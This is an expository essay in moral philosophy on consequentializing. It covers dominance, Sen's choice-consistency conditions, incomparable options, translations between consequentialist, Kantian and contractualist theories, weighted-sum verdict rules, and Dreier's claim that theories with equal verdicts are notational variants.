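A theory can violate dominance by letting people do less than the best. Brown invents a version of utilitarianism on which an act is right if it produces at least 0.8 times as much welfare as every alternative. Suppose three options produce 120, 100 and 80 units. The minimum is 96, so the 100-unit option is right and the 80-unit option is wrong. If we replace the 120-unit option with one that produces 60, the minimum falls to 80. The 80-unit option is now right, although the 100-unit option is still available.

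Satisficing theories permit any act that is good enough. Peterson uses them to explain supererogation, since the best act then goes beyond duty. This account ignores whether the extra good requires any sacrifice from the agent. If you could save a second person just by pressing a different button, then according to common sense you would usually have a duty to do so, rather than deserve praise for it.

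Theodore Sider's self-other utilitarianism considers whether a loss falls on the agent or on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it permits an act unless some alternative is better both overall and for everyone except the agent. Suppose you have one aspirin and a severe headache, and a stranger has a mild one. Taking the aspirin yourself would relieve more pain, but you may give it to the stranger because that is better for them.

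Sider's theory permits you to sacrifice yourself in this way but not to favour yourself. In the two-painkiller case, giving them away is better overall and better for others, so the theory requires it. Portmore's version, Schefflerian utilitarianism, permits you either to give them away or to keep them.

Adding a third option shows how Portmore's version conflicts with dominance.

| Option | Others' welfare | Ordinary total | Total with your share × 10 |
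|---|---|---|---|
| Take both tablets | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Give one to each stranger | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Give one to the first stranger and waste the other | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Portmore compares options on two scores, others' welfare and a total that counts your share ten times. Helping only the first stranger and wasting the other tablet is wrong, because giving one to each stranger scores higher on both. Taking both tablets yourself is permissible. Now suppose a locked door keeps you from the second stranger, so you can only take both tablets or help the first stranger and waste the other tablet. Neither option scores higher on both, so both are permissible. These verdicts seem sensible, but they violate dominance. Helping only the first stranger was wrong when taking both tablets was right, so dominance doesn't allow it to become right while taking both is still an option.

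The all or nothing problem is a more dramatic version. It may be permissible to stay outside a collapsing building, but if you go in, it seems wrong to save one person when you could save two with no extra sacrifice. Such cases also make it hard to say which acts are morally better. Faraci discusses the principle that a permissible act is always morally better than an impermissible one in the same set of options. Benjamin Ferguson and Sebastian Köhler consider this common sense, but they describe cases that appear to conflict with it. The tablets may be such a case. When you can reach both strangers, the principle ranks taking both tablets above helping only one stranger, but most people would rank helping higher if the first stranger were the only one you could reach.

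Brown describes Sider's theory slightly differently, as permitting any act that comes first on at least one of the two rankings. Brown's version forbids a compromise that comes second on both, while the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy may permit it.

Neither version shows which permissible acts go beyond duty. Dietrich and List suggest adding a second rule that picks out the permissible options a saint or hero might choose. An act is then supererogatory if this rule picks it out and excludes some other permissible option.

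A theory with two rankings still excludes some verdicts. Every finite menu has at least one option that no alternative beats on both rankings, so there are no dilemmas. Removing an option also never makes a permissible act wrong, because an act that nothing beats in a long menu is still unbeaten in a shorter one.

### The last apple

The economist Amartya Sen described a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a bowl. She happily takes an apple when there are two, but politeness forbids her to take that same apple when her only other option is to take nothing.

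Dietrich and List use a similar example from Sen, in which it is rude to take the biggest piece of cake. If there are large, medium and small pieces, a guest may take the medium or the small one. If the large piece is gone, the guest may take only the small one, because the medium piece is now the biggest. No single ranking of the pieces fits both cases, since the first requires the medium and small pieces to be tied and the second requires the small piece to rank higher.

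Choice theorists use two consistency conditions to test whether verdicts could come from a single ranking. Suppose menu $B$ contains everything in menu $A$, and perhaps more.

- Condition α: if $x$ is in $A$ and $x \in P(B)$, then $x \in P(A)$. Removing other options never makes a permissible act wrong.
- Condition β: if $x$ and $y$ are both in $P(A)$, then $P(B)$ contains both of them or neither. Adding options never separates two acts that were both permissible.

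If a theory permits at least one option in every finite menu, its verdicts come from a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy both conditions. For one person's choices, satisfying both is equivalent to dominance. To see why dominance implies α, suppose that $x$ is permissible in the long menu but wrong in the short one. Some other option $y$ must be permissible in the short menu. Dominance then makes $x$ wrong wherever $y$ is available, including in the long menu, which contradicts the assumption that $x$ is permissible there.

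The two conditions help explain why some of these theories are harder to repair than others. Satisficing meets α but violates β. The options that produce 100 and 80 are both permissible until we add the one that produces 120, which makes only the 80 wrong. Portmore's theory violates β in the same way. Politeness violates α, which is more serious because, if an act is right whenever nothing available outranks it, no fixed set of pairwise comparisons can reproduce the guest's verdicts, even if the comparisons are incomplete or form a cycle.

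The natural repair is to treat taking the last apple as having a different outcome from taking one of two, because it leaves the bowl empty. This seems fair if outcomes are whole worlds, and we can then rank leaving the bowl empty below taking nothing. The repair still excludes some rules. For example, if we describe outcomes only by whether any fruit is left, the ranking can't fit a rule that permits the guest to leave a pear but forbids her to leave a plum.

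It is less clear that this works for satisficing. The option that produces 80 is wrong because another available option would have produced 120, and an option that nobody took may not be part of how the world went. We could still put it into the outcome by including the whole menu in the description of each act. But then no outcome appears in more than one menu, so dominance can never be violated. Dietrich and List point out that this makes representing a theory trivial. With a complete ranking, maximisation would then exclude only dilemmas.

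Dietrich and List prefer to keep facts about the menu out of the description of an option. They represent a theory by specifying which properties matter in each context and which sets of properties outweigh which others. Some properties, such as being the biggest piece of cake on offer, depend on the other options. A theory can still require people to choose the best option by a standard that includes such properties, but that standard then depends on more than consequences.

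### Options that nobody can rank

A complete ranking also assumes that we can compare any two outcomes. Suikkanen takes an example from Walter Sinnott-Armstrong in which you can keep a promise to a friend only by causing him considerable pain. Perhaps neither keeping the promise nor breaking it is better.

The two options could still be equally good, but the small-improvement argument suggests that they aren't. Imagine that keeping the promise would cause a minute less pain. That would be a slight improvement, but it still might not make keeping the promise better than breaking it. Write $K$ for keeping it, $K^+$ for keeping it with slightly less pain, and $B$ for breaking it. If $K$ and $B$ were equally good, then

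$$K^+ \succ K \ \text{ and } \ K \sim B \quad \text{would imply} \quad K^+ \succ B$$

So if $K^+$ isn't better than $B$, $K$ and $B$ aren't equally good. The conclusion is that they are incomparable. One might reply that we don't know which is better, or that "better" is too vague to settle the question. We can be unsure about $K^+$ and $B$ without knowing that neither is better.

If some options are incomparable, "choose the best" can mean two different things. Sen distinguished an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, which no other option beats:

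$$x \text{ is optimal if } x \succeq y \text{ for every } y \in A$$

$$x \text{ is maximal if there is no } y \in A \text{ such that } y \succ x$$

If you can only keep the promise or break it, both options are maximal and neither is optimal. A theory that permits only optimal options therefore makes both wrong, which gives consequentializers another way to represent dilemmas. Suikkanen objects that this may produce too many dilemmas. Suppose you promise to meet a friend at a café, and a demon then threatens to give her 20 years of excruciating pain if you go. If keeping promises and avoiding harm are always incomparable, this case is also a dilemma, though it seems obvious that you should stay away.

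Permitting every maximal option would avoid the dilemma, but you would be free to go to the café. Either way, we would have to treat promises and harms as incomparable only when neither is much more serious than the other.

Brown argues that a maximiser should permit every maximal option, meaning every option that no other is better than. Suppose someone promises to show you one of the most impressive sights in Great Britain, in the sense that no other sight is more impressive, and takes you to Salisbury Cathedral. You later learn that no sight is more impressive than the cathedral, but that neither it nor Stonehenge is at least as impressive as the other. You would have no reason to complain. Similarly, an option that is no worse than any other is among the best, so a consequentialist ought to permit it.

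This approach fits many of the theories that violate dominance. Brown imagines someone who thinks we can't compare different people's welfare and therefore forbids an act only if some alternative would make someone better off and nobody worse off. Suppose the options are to give Ann 2 units, give Ann 1 unit, or give Bob 1 unit. Giving Ann 1 is wrong, because she could have 2, while giving Bob 1 is permissible. If the only options are to give Ann 1 or Bob 1, both are permissible. No complete ranking gives these verdicts, but an incomplete one does if it ranks Ann's 2 above her 1 and leaves Bob's 1 incomparable with both. Satisficing can be handled similarly, by ranking one option above another only when it produces more than 1.25 times as much welfare.

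Brown still doesn't accept these theories as consequentialist, because more than one incomplete ranking fits them. If two options are equally good, we can call them incomparable instead without changing which options are maximal in any menu. Verdicts can therefore show that two options aren't equally good, as in the small-improvement argument, but never that two options are. He concludes that defining consequentialism this way is unattractive.

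His objection is about how much we can learn about the ranking from the verdicts, not whether a ranking can reproduce them. Choosing maximal options still rules out dilemmas in finite menus, and it rules out the polite guest's verdicts unless we redescribe her options. But it rules out less as more options become incomparable. If no two different options were comparable, no option would be better than another, and every act would be permissible.

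## Does translating every theory into every other show that none is privileged?

All the translations so far have been from other moral theories into consequentialism. If nobody can translate in the opposite direction, consequentialism has an advantage that no other family of theories can match. Martin Peterson defends roughly this view. Other consequentializers think that consequentialism has a special appeal, which a theory of rights or duties gains by being rewritten as a ranking of outcomes.

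### Two reasons to prefer the consequentialist version

Peterson claims that theories based on rights, duties or virtues can't absorb consequentialism in return, because they can't account for the fundamental moral importance of consequences. He calls this an asymmetry and infers that it would be preferable to be a consequentialist. In a longer extract in *(Almost) every moral theory can be represented by a utility function*, he adds that it would be "virtually impossible" not to be one.

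Some philosophers deny that consequentialism can absorb all its rivals. Hurley (2022), in *The Consequentializing Argument Against...Consequentializing?*, argues that it can't absorb even Aristotelian virtue ethics or Kantian ethics if the resulting theory must both give the right verdicts and be a substantive version of consequentialism.

The rest of Peterson's argument depends on the word "fundamental". If accounting for the fundamental importance of consequences requires saying that they are what ultimately makes acts right, then no rival of consequentialism can do it. But by the same standard, a consequentialist can't account for the fundamental importance of rights, since she thinks violating a right is wrong only because its outcome ranks low. If matching verdicts is enough, she can account for rights, but then her rivals need only match her verdicts to account for consequences. The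 asymmetry seems to come from holding consequentialism to the easier standard and its rivals to the harder one.

The argument from appeal starts with the British philosopher Philippa Foot, who rejected utilitarianism but tried in 1985 to explain why it still tempted people who disliked its verdicts. She answered that it seems wrong to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Foot wanted to make this thought less persuasive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued that we can understand a "best outcome" only as the one that benevolence would favour among those that justice permits.

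Consequentializers call whatever makes consequentialism so attractive the Compelling Idea. On an agent-relative ranking, the idea would be that each person may always bring about the outcome that is best relative to them. It can't be that people may always bring about the best outcome, because then someone could break a promise if that prevented two other promises from being broken. Mark Schroeder objects that he understands "good" and "good for someone", but not "good relative to someone", and so can't see why the agent-relative idea would appeal to anybody.

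Douglas Portmore's version avoids the phrase by saying that people may always bring about the outcome they have most reason to prefer. This doesn't need a special kind of goodness, since we already think parents can reasonably prefer their own child's safety to another child's. It also explains what utilitarianism and egoism have in common, because both tell people to bring about what they ought to prefer and disagree only about what that is. If Portmore is right, the consequentialist version of common-sense morality gives the same familiar verdicts as ordinary deontology but also includes the Compelling Idea, which ordinary deontology lacks.

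### A list of commandments

The simplest way to translate in the other direction is to turn each verdict of the target theory into a command. Sachs (2008), in *Can Consequentialization Advance the Cause of Consequentialism?*, proposes a list of such commands in the style of the Ten Commandments. If utilitarianism implies that it is wrong to kill Jones, the list includes "DON'T kill Jones". The list neither ranks nor mentions outcomes.

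Sachs's list can also copy theories with moral dilemmas, which a complete ranking can't. For David, who promised to call his wife and his friend at the same moment, the list can contain "DON'T call your wife", "DON'T call your friend" and "DON'T call neither". The list doesn't help him, but it records the verdicts correctly. If copying more theories were an advantage, the list would have an advantage over maximisation.

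The philosopher Shelly Kagan compared a similar list to a shopping list, a complaint Baumann takes up in *Going Algorithmic*. A moral principle should apply to more than one situation and shouldn't contain names such as "Jones". We could replace the name with a very detailed description of the situation, but the description might still fit only one case.

Grouping similar cases reduces the number of commandments a little. If the target theory never permits torturing innocent people for its own sake, one general commandment can replace many particular ones. But a consequentialist theory may permit torture when the alternatives are terrible enough, so a general ban on torture would give some wrong verdicts.

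Baumann suggests that deontologists already have tools for handling such exceptions. The doctrine of double effect says, roughly, that it can be permissible to cause a foreseen but unintended harm, even when it would be wrong to cause that harm intentionally. A deontologist could keep the ban on killing and describe some of the killings that utilitarianism requires as side effects of saving people. This may work for diverting a runaway vehicle away from five people and towards one. It is much less convincing for a surgeon who takes a healthy patient's organs, because he saves the others by using the patient.

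W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties is more flexible. A prima facie duty settles what someone should do if nothing else is at stake, but other duties can outweigh it. A deontologist can therefore keep a general duty not to kill and say that the duty to save lives outweighs it whenever utilitarianism requires killing. The difficulty is setting the weights. If the only way to find out which duty is weightier is to ask what a utilitarian would do, the theory is still Sachs's list in different words.

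### Ranking acts directly

Hurley, in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing*, offers a translation that keeps the consequentialist's ranking but applies it to acts instead of outcomes. Whatever the consequentialist uses to rank outcomes becomes a reason for or against an act. The best act is then the one the strongest reasons support, and people ought to do it.

In Mara's case, the fact that A would produce 12 units of welfare becomes a stronger reason to choose A than the corresponding facts are to choose B or C. A is therefore the best act, just as a utilitarian judges it to have the best outcome. Hurley concludes that for any plausible consequentialist theory, we can construct an equivalent version of deontology.

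There is some precedent for talking about deontology in this way. Barbara Herman argues that value is central to Kant's ethics, and that we can assess actions as better or worse without mentioning their consequences. Baumann replies that most people don't expect a deontological theory to look like this, since many deontologists say that duties determine what is right without any ranking.

It is also hard to see what is deontological about a theory on which welfare provides all the reasons for action. Hurley himself says that a consequentialist can accept his framework and add that the value of outcomes provides all those reasons. His framework therefore looks more like neutral ground between the families of moral theory than a translation into one of them.

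### Kantian and contractualist copies

A deontologist who has copied another theory's verdicts still needs to explain them. Portmore's *Consequentializing moral theories* gives a method by which a Kantian can reach every utilitarian verdict. The Kantian starts with the principle that an act is permissible exactly when it treats humanity as an end in itself and never merely as a means. She then insists that whatever is relevant under utilitarianism is relevant to whether an act treats humanity in this way.

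For utilitarianism, this means giving equal consideration to everyone's interests in maximising total utility. In the surgeon case, if killing one patient would save five and maximise utility, the Kantianizer has to say that the surgeon doesn't treat that patient merely as a means. The Kantianizer can point out that the surgeon counted the patient's interests equally with everyone else's, but many Kantians would think this changes the meaning of their principle.

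Suikkanen's *Ethical Theories as Methods of Ethics* does something similar with contractualism, in much more detail. In T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Suikkanen treats this as one example of a more general form, in which we list the moral codes that everybody could adopt together, rank them, and let the highest-ranked code determine what is permissible. Scanlon ranks codes by the strength of people's objections to living under them. We can copy another theory by changing what people may object to, and how strongly.

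Suikkanen's simplest example is a theory on which it is wrong to type thank-you notes. The contractualizer says that receiving a typed note is such a burden that people can reject any code that allows it. In another case, Ann can prevent Ben from killing five people by killing an innocent bystander herself. To forbid this, the contractualizer says that having to kill someone gives Ann a very strong objection to any code that requires it. Her objection also has to be stronger than that of any of the five people who will otherwise die, which is hard to justify because her burden leaves her alive.

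People may also object to a code that leaves them too little freedom to choose, so the highest-ranked code may permit them to do less than the best. To include moral dilemmas, Suikkanen uses the case of Sophie, the mother in William Styron's novel who must choose which of her children will be killed. Her children might object so strongly to any code that permits one of her options that the highest-ranked code forbids all her options.

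Utilitarianism is the hardest target, because Scanlon compares individual objections and doesn't add them up. Suikkanen suggests dropping this restriction, or asking people to choose a code as if they were equally likely to turn out to be anyone. If there are $n$ people with welfare levels $w_1, \dots, w_n$, each person's expected welfare is then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i$$

When the number of people is fixed, this average is highest exactly when total welfare is highest. In Mara's case, the expected welfare of someone who might be either person is 6 for A, 5.5 for B and 4 for C, which is the utilitarian ranking.

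However, Suikkanen's contractualists rank codes, while a classical utilitarian ranks acts. The code that would produce the most happiness if everyone adopted it might forbid surgeons from killing patients, even though one secret killing would produce more happiness. To match the utilitarian, the contractualizer would have to rank acts directly, or show that the code with the best results always requires the act with the best results. Suikkanen mentions that there is a contractualism about acts, but he builds his argument on codes.

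### Can a rival share the appeal?

These copies show how someone can reach consequentialist verdicts without being a consequentialist, but they don't answer the claim that only consequentialism has the Compelling Idea. Sachs replies that a rival can adopt the consequentializer's ranking.

A deontologist may think that Abe must keep his promise. A consequentializer reproduces this verdict by saying that Abe has most reason to prefer the outcome in which he keeps it. The deontologist can agree, and can then accept that Abe may always bring about the outcome he has most reason to prefer, because this never conflicts with her verdicts. Her explanation is still that he must keep his promise because he made it.

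Sachs defends this move by appealing to "the transitivity of consistency". The rival theory is consistent with a set of verdicts, the verdicts are consistent with the Compelling Idea, and so the theory is consistent with the Compelling Idea. The argument fails as stated because consistency isn't transitive. "It is Tuesday" is consistent with both "it is raining" and "it isn't raining", which contradict each other. The reply still works in Abe's case because the deontologist had no view about which outcomes Abe should prefer, so she could add the consequentializer's view to her own.

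Sachs recognises that this won't work for theories that already rank outcomes, such as rule-consequentialism or Ross's theory. For those he falls back on his list of commandments, which gives the same verdicts and makes no claims about outcomes. This shows that some non-consequentialist theory can have both the verdicts and the Compelling Idea. But it might not reassure a follower of Ross, because her own theory still lacks the appeal that the very long list has.

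People accepted the Compelling Idea without being consequentialists before anyone made this reply. According to *Why Consequentialism’s “Compelling Idea” Is Not*, Samuel Scheffler used it to argue for a hybrid theory that rejects consequentialism. The theory always permits people to do what is best but doesn't always require them to.

Hurley thinks the idea that it is permissible to do what is best sounds compelling only because it is ambiguous. If "what is best" means the act that the strongest reasons support, hardly anyone denies the idea, and Kantians and virtue ethicists could accept it in their own terms, without ranking outcomes. But consequentialists take the phrase to mean the act with the best outcome, and their opponents deny the idea on that reading.

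Consequentialists can avoid these replies by adding an explanation to the Compelling Idea. On this version, an act is right *because* of the agent's reasons for preferring its outcome. Sachs calls this a determination claim, because it identifies the facts that determine whether an act is right. He accepts that rival theories can't adopt it. A contractualist can agree that an act is wrong whenever an alternative would have a better outcome, but she will say it is wrong because no reasonable set of rules would allow it.

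Sachs doubts that this explanation is what attracts people. If Jones stalks and kills an innocent person, it seems mistaken to explain why the killing is wrong by comparing its outcome with others. He adds that "best" can't mean "morally best" here. Permissible acts are morally better than impermissible ones, so we would need to know which acts are permissible before ranking the outcomes. If "best" has some non-moral sense, he thinks few philosophers would find the claim compelling.

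Portmore bases the explanation on a view about action. People who act intentionally always have some end, so it seems natural that reasons for an act come from reasons for wanting that end. Opponents can accept this fairly easily, because the end may be the act itself. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone may run just to run. If every act counts as an attempt to bring something about in this weak sense, it is hard to see why the value of what an act brings about should explain whether the act is right.

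The *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes (2026)* describes a wider version of this dispute. Hurley argues that anyone who accepts what he calls the Standard Theory of Action is committed to consequentialism, and that we should reject the Standard Theory. So consequentialism's strongest claim to a unique appeal may depend on a theory of action that consequentialists would have to defend separately.

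### The generic argument

All of these translations connect one theory's right-maker with another theory's verdicts. The generic argument tries to show that, because anyone can do this, no theory gains anything from it:

1. For any right-maker F and any theory T, we can claim that an act is F exactly when T permits it.
2. If we add that acts are permissible because they are F, we get a theory with all of T's verdicts.
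3. So we can express any theory in terms of any right-maker.
4. If we can express any theory in a given form, the fact that a theory fits the form is no reason to believe it.
5. So no form favours any theory.

Baumann has a counterexample to premise 1. Imagine a theory on which acts are right because they benefit God's chosen people, and which specifies exactly who they are. Utilitarianism sometimes requires one of them to suffer so that other people can benefit more. We can't claim that such an act benefits the chosen people, because, as described, it doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the necessary proviso that the two features can coincide.

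The same problem affects some versions of consequentialism. If acts are right because they produce the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, we can't reproduce the verdicts of a theory on which people must keep promises even when breaking them would produce more pleasure. To fit those verdicts, the account of what makes acts right has to be vague or flexible enough. "Has the highest-ranked outcome" is very flexible until someone supplies the ranking. It is therefore unfair to compare a version of consequentialism that leaves its ranking unspecified with a theory of rights that already specifies the rights.

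Principles that leave a lot open still differ in how much they leave open. Suppose a theory T permits torturing people for fun. A ranking of outcomes could put such torture at the top, and someone could claim that God wills it. But it is much harder to see what "respect for humanity" would mean if torturing people for fun could express it. Limiting the argument to plausible theories avoids this example, but then we need to know which theories are plausible before translating them.

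Premise 2 is safer because it concerns only verdicts, but the new theory may still explain nothing. If someone asks why an act shows respect for humanity, and our only answer is that utilitarianism permits it, then respect plays no part in explaining why the act is permitted. Hurley makes this complaint about consequentialist copies that rank acts first and then rank outcomes to match, which makes the ranking of outcomes "an explanatory fifth wheel".

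A copy can avoid this if there is an independent reason for connecting F with the verdicts. Abe's special responsibility for his own promises is such a reason, because we can accept or reject it without first deciding whether he may break one. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory requires a parent to turn his daughter in to the police, although it seems he should prefer the outcome in which he doesn't. A consequentialist can match the verdict only by giving up this judgement about what he should prefer.

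Premise 4 seems right, but it concerns only how much we can express, not how credible the results are. We can write both true and false claims in English, so writing a claim in English gives us no reason to believe it. Still, some claims in English are much more likely to be true than others.

We can put the point in terms of probability. Write $K$ for the claim that respect for humanity is what makes acts right, and $M$ for the claim that acts show respect exactly when they maximise happiness. The Kantian version of utilitarianism needs both, so its probability is

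$$P(K \text{ and } M) = P(K) \cdot P(M \mid K)$$

Someone who gives $K$ a probability of 0.5, but thinks $M$ has only a 0.02 chance of being true if $K$ is, should give the combination a probability of 0.01. She might give a much higher probability to a version of $K$ on which respect requires consent. Both theories have the same form, but the generic argument gives her no reason to treat them as equally probable.

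Suikkanen draws a narrower conclusion from his translations. If every theory has a version with the verdicts we want, we can't choose between consequentialism and contractualism by checking their verdicts. He suggests treating them as methods for thinking about hard moral questions and using whichever is more helpful in each case. We could also compare the theories' explanations, as Portmore and Hurley do, since these still differ as much after translation.

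### When the form can't take any shape

The generic argument also assumes that the right-maker can select any pattern of verdicts whatever. Many formal methods are less permissive. Suppose we describe each act by a fixed set of yes/no features, give each feature a positive or negative weight, and permit an act when the weights of its features add up to at least some threshold $t$:

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n \geq t$$

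Here $x_i$ is 1 if the act has feature $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. With two features there are four kinds of act, so there are $2^4 = 16$ ways to sort them into permitted and forbidden. A weighted sum can produce 14 of them.

One of the two patterns it can't produce arises when either of two drugs alone will cure a patient, but she will die if she gets both or neither. The features are giving the first drug and giving the second, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. Since giving neither is wrong, $t$ must be above 0. Since either drug alone is permissible, $w_1$ and $w_2$ must each be at least $t$, so their sum must be at least $2t$. But giving both is wrong, so the sum must also be below $t$, which is impossible when $t$ is positive.

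The other pattern that no weights produce is the opposite one. For example, a fairness rule might permit giving treats to both of two children or to neither, but forbid giving a treat to only one.

| Yes/no features | Kinds of act | Possible verdict patterns | Patterns from a weighted sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 14 | 87.5% |
| 3 | 8 | 256 | 104 | 40.6% |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 2.9% |

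We can check the figure for three features by picturing the eight kinds of act as the corners of a cube. A weighted sum with a threshold corresponds to a flat cut through the cube, with every act on one side permitted. The permitted side can contain no corners (1 way), one corner (8), the two ends of an edge (12) or three corners of a face (24). It can also contain four corners, either a whole face or a corner with its three neighbours (14 in total). By symmetry, the counts for five to eight corners are 24, 12, 8 and 1, which brings the total to 104. The figure for four features appears in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, under the name "threshold functions".

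Kagan criticised this kind of addition in "The Additive Fallacy" (1988). Philosophers often compare two cases that differ in only one feature, such as killing someone and letting him die, and use the verdicts to decide whether that feature matters in general. Kagan argued that this assumes each feature makes a separate contribution to the total. Features might combine in other ways, such as one multiplying the effect of another. Killing might then be much worse than letting die in most cases, but no worse when the person who dies is attacking you.

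According to Jonathan Dancy's holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case can count against it, or not count at all, in another. Giving the first drug is an example, because it helps the patient only if she doesn't get the second. With two or three features, every pattern that a weighted sum can't represent involves a reversal of this kind.

With four features, addition can fail even if no feature changes direction. Suppose someone may search a house if the owner consents and is an adult, or if there is a warrant and a police officer does the searching. Each feature only counts in favour of a search. The weights for consent and adulthood must together reach the threshold $t$, and so must those for a warrant and an officer, so the four weights add up to at least $2t$. But consent and a warrant aren't enough if the owner is a child and the searcher isn't an officer,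 and an adult owner and an officer aren't enough without consent or a warrant. Each of these pairs must add up to less than $t$, so the same four weights must also add up to less than $2t$, which is a contradiction.

Some of Dancy's examples don't cause this problem. He points out that if I borrow a book from you, that is usually a reason for me to return it, but not if you stole it from a library. A weighted sum can match these verdicts if the borrowing has a weight of 1, the theft has a weight of −1, and I have to return the book when the total is at least 1. Dancy would say that the theft removes the reason to return the book, while the sum counts the theft as a reason against returning it. We can't tell from the verdicts alone which is right.

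A weighted sum can also handle the drug case if we add a third feature, giving both drugs, with a weight of −2. Either drug alone then scores 1, while both together score 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. If every combination of features can have its own weight, a weighted sum can reproduce any pattern. So the restriction matters only if we have to choose the features before looking at the verdicts, or if we limit which combinations can have their own weight.

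### Is a short rule more likely to be right?

Allowing every combination of features makes the rule long. With four features, an ordinary weighted sum needs five numbers, counting four weights and a threshold. Adding a weight for every combination brings the total to 16, the number of rows in the full table of verdicts. With 20 features, the ordinary sum needs 21 numbers and the rule with every combination needs 1,048,576.

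A short rule has fewer opportunities to fit the verdicts by luck, which is a better argument for brevity than that short rules are easier to teach and remember, since ease doesn't make a rule true. Suppose people judge acts with all 16 combinations of four yes-or-no features before anyone has proposed a rule, and a weighted sum then fits every judgement. A pattern of judgements chosen at random would have only about a 1 in 35 chance of fitting some weighted sum, so the good fit is some evidence that the judgements depend on the features in this way. A table that lists a verdict for each combination would have fitted any judgements, so its fit isn't evidence of anything.

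But people don't make moral judgements at random. Someone who dislikes lying usually counts it against an act in most cases, which makes an additive pattern more likely from the start. The fit is evidence about how people judge, and they might all be using the same crude shortcut. We need a reason to trust their judgements before we can treat the fit as evidence about right and wrong.

A short rule can also give verdicts on cases that nobody has considered. If we choose the weights using 12 of the 16 verdicts, we can test them on the other four, which a table of the 12 wouldn't cover. Baumann makes the related point that we expect a moral theory to show how its verdicts are connected, which Sachs's list of separate commands doesn't do.

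A theory can look shorter than it is. "Do what God wills" and "choose the highest-ranked outcome" are both short, but we can't apply either until we know what God wills or how the outcomes rank. If the ranking is a table of someone's verdicts, the whole theory is as long as the table. Translating a theory into another's terms also usually makes it slightly longer. For example, "treat humanity as an end, which means maximising happiness" contains everything in "maximise happiness" and adds a claim about humanity. Favouring shorter theories therefore gives an original theory a small advantage over its translations, whether or not the original is consequentialist.

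Comparing one original theory with another is harder. Utilitarianism is shorter than Ross's list of duties, but Ross thought fitting the moral facts mattered more than simplicity. Length also depends on the language we use. "Treat both children alike" is a short rule in English, but no weighted sum of the two original features can express it.

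## If two theories give the same verdicts, are they the same theory?

James Dreier thinks that a deontological theory and a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts differ only in the way that Celsius and Fahrenheit readings do. Someone who says that water boils at 100 °C doesn't disagree with someone who says that it boils at 212 °F, because both are reporting the same temperature. If Dreier is right, writing ethics as maximisation can't favour consequentialism over deontology, because the two versions are one theory stated in two ways.

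The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his argument roughly as follows:

- Every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts in every possible case.
- Theories that must always have the same verdicts are notational variants, meaning that they differ only in wording.
- So the distinction between consequentialist and non-consequentialist theories is empty.

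Brown's examples cast doubt on whether every plausible theory has a counterpart. Even if every one does, it isn't obvious that two theories with the same verdicts are the same theory. A triangle has equal sides exactly when it has equal angles, but having equal sides isn't the same thing as having equal angles, since a rhombus has equal sides and usually has unequal angles. So Dreier needs a reason to think that matching verdicts are enough to make two ethical theories the same.

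### Goodness and what to choose

Dreier starts with the American philosopher John Rawls, who insisted that equality in an outcome helps to make the act that produces it right, but doesn't make the outcome good. Suppose someone else says that equality is a good feature of outcomes, and therefore helps to make acts right. Equality helps to make acts right in both theories, so Dreier concludes that the two people differ only over the word "good", even if they think they disagree about more than that.

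To extend this to every theory, Dreier needs a claim about good outcomes in general. In 1939 A. C. Ewing defined the good as whatever people should bring about if nothing else is at stake. On that definition, a deontologist who thinks it can be wrong to bring about the best outcome is misusing the word "best", which seems too quick a way to win the argument. Dreier makes a weaker claim. Following Philippa Foot, he suspects that any idea of a good outcome we may have had before doing moral theory was too vague to differ from our idea of which outcome to choose. If he is right, calling an outcome the best is much the same as saying that it is the one to choose, and in that sense every theory tells people to choose the best outcome.

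S. Andrew Schroeder points out in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* that a consequentializer cannot use both Dreier's argument and Douglas Portmore's. Portmore recommends the consequentialist version of a theory because it includes the Compelling Idea, which in its simplest form says that people may always do what is best. If "best" means "most worthy of choice", this is true by definition and everybody already accepts it. And if the original theory and its consequentialist counterpart are the same theory, the counterpart cannot be more attractive.

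Schroeder's main reply to Dreier is that goodness may be only one of the things that make an option worth choosing. He takes an example from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 considered a theory on which people should maximise the total happiness of all living beings, but never use or sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in degrees, and one creature's gain can make up for another's loss. The ban only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden, and it rests on the separateness of persons, not on happiness. Someone who holds this theory therefore has a reason, beyond attachment to certain words, to call happiness good and to refuse to call obeying the ban good.

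Dreier describes his own view of goodness as a hunch, so this may be enough to answer it. He could defend it more strongly by claiming that morality contains only verdicts. There would then be no facts about why acts are right, and theories with the same verdicts would not differ on anything. Schroeder considers this defence but notes that many ethicists would find it hard to believe and that Dreier doesn't argue for it.

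### What a single ranking can hide

Even people who reject Dreier's view may use a consequentialist model for convenience, but Schroeder warns that this has drawbacks. Suppose a doctor can spend the afternoon persuading parents to have their children vaccinated, which would do 10 units of good. She could instead go home early, which would do 6, or secretly vaccinate all the children against their parents' wishes, which would do 14. Her moral theory requires her to do as much good as she can without secretly acting against the parents' wishes.

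The theory requires her to persuade the parents. Going home is wrong because it does too little good, while vaccinating the children secretly is wrong even though it does the most good. A ranking that gives absolute priority to the constraint puts persuasion first, going home second and secret vaccination last. We can't tell from the ranking alone whether secret vaccination comes last because it would do a lot of harm or because it breaks the constraint.

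Schroeder calls acts like secret vaccination "better-but-wrong". He thinks they may call for different responses from the people affected, and perhaps for separate treatment in theories of punishment and forgiveness. But they are hard to notice in the philosopher Paul McNamara's system of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. McNamara orders possible worlds from more to less morally acceptable, which helps him define acts that go beyond duty. McNamara has briefly mentioned going back to the separate orderings behind a combined one, but Schroeder could find no published work in which McNamara does this.

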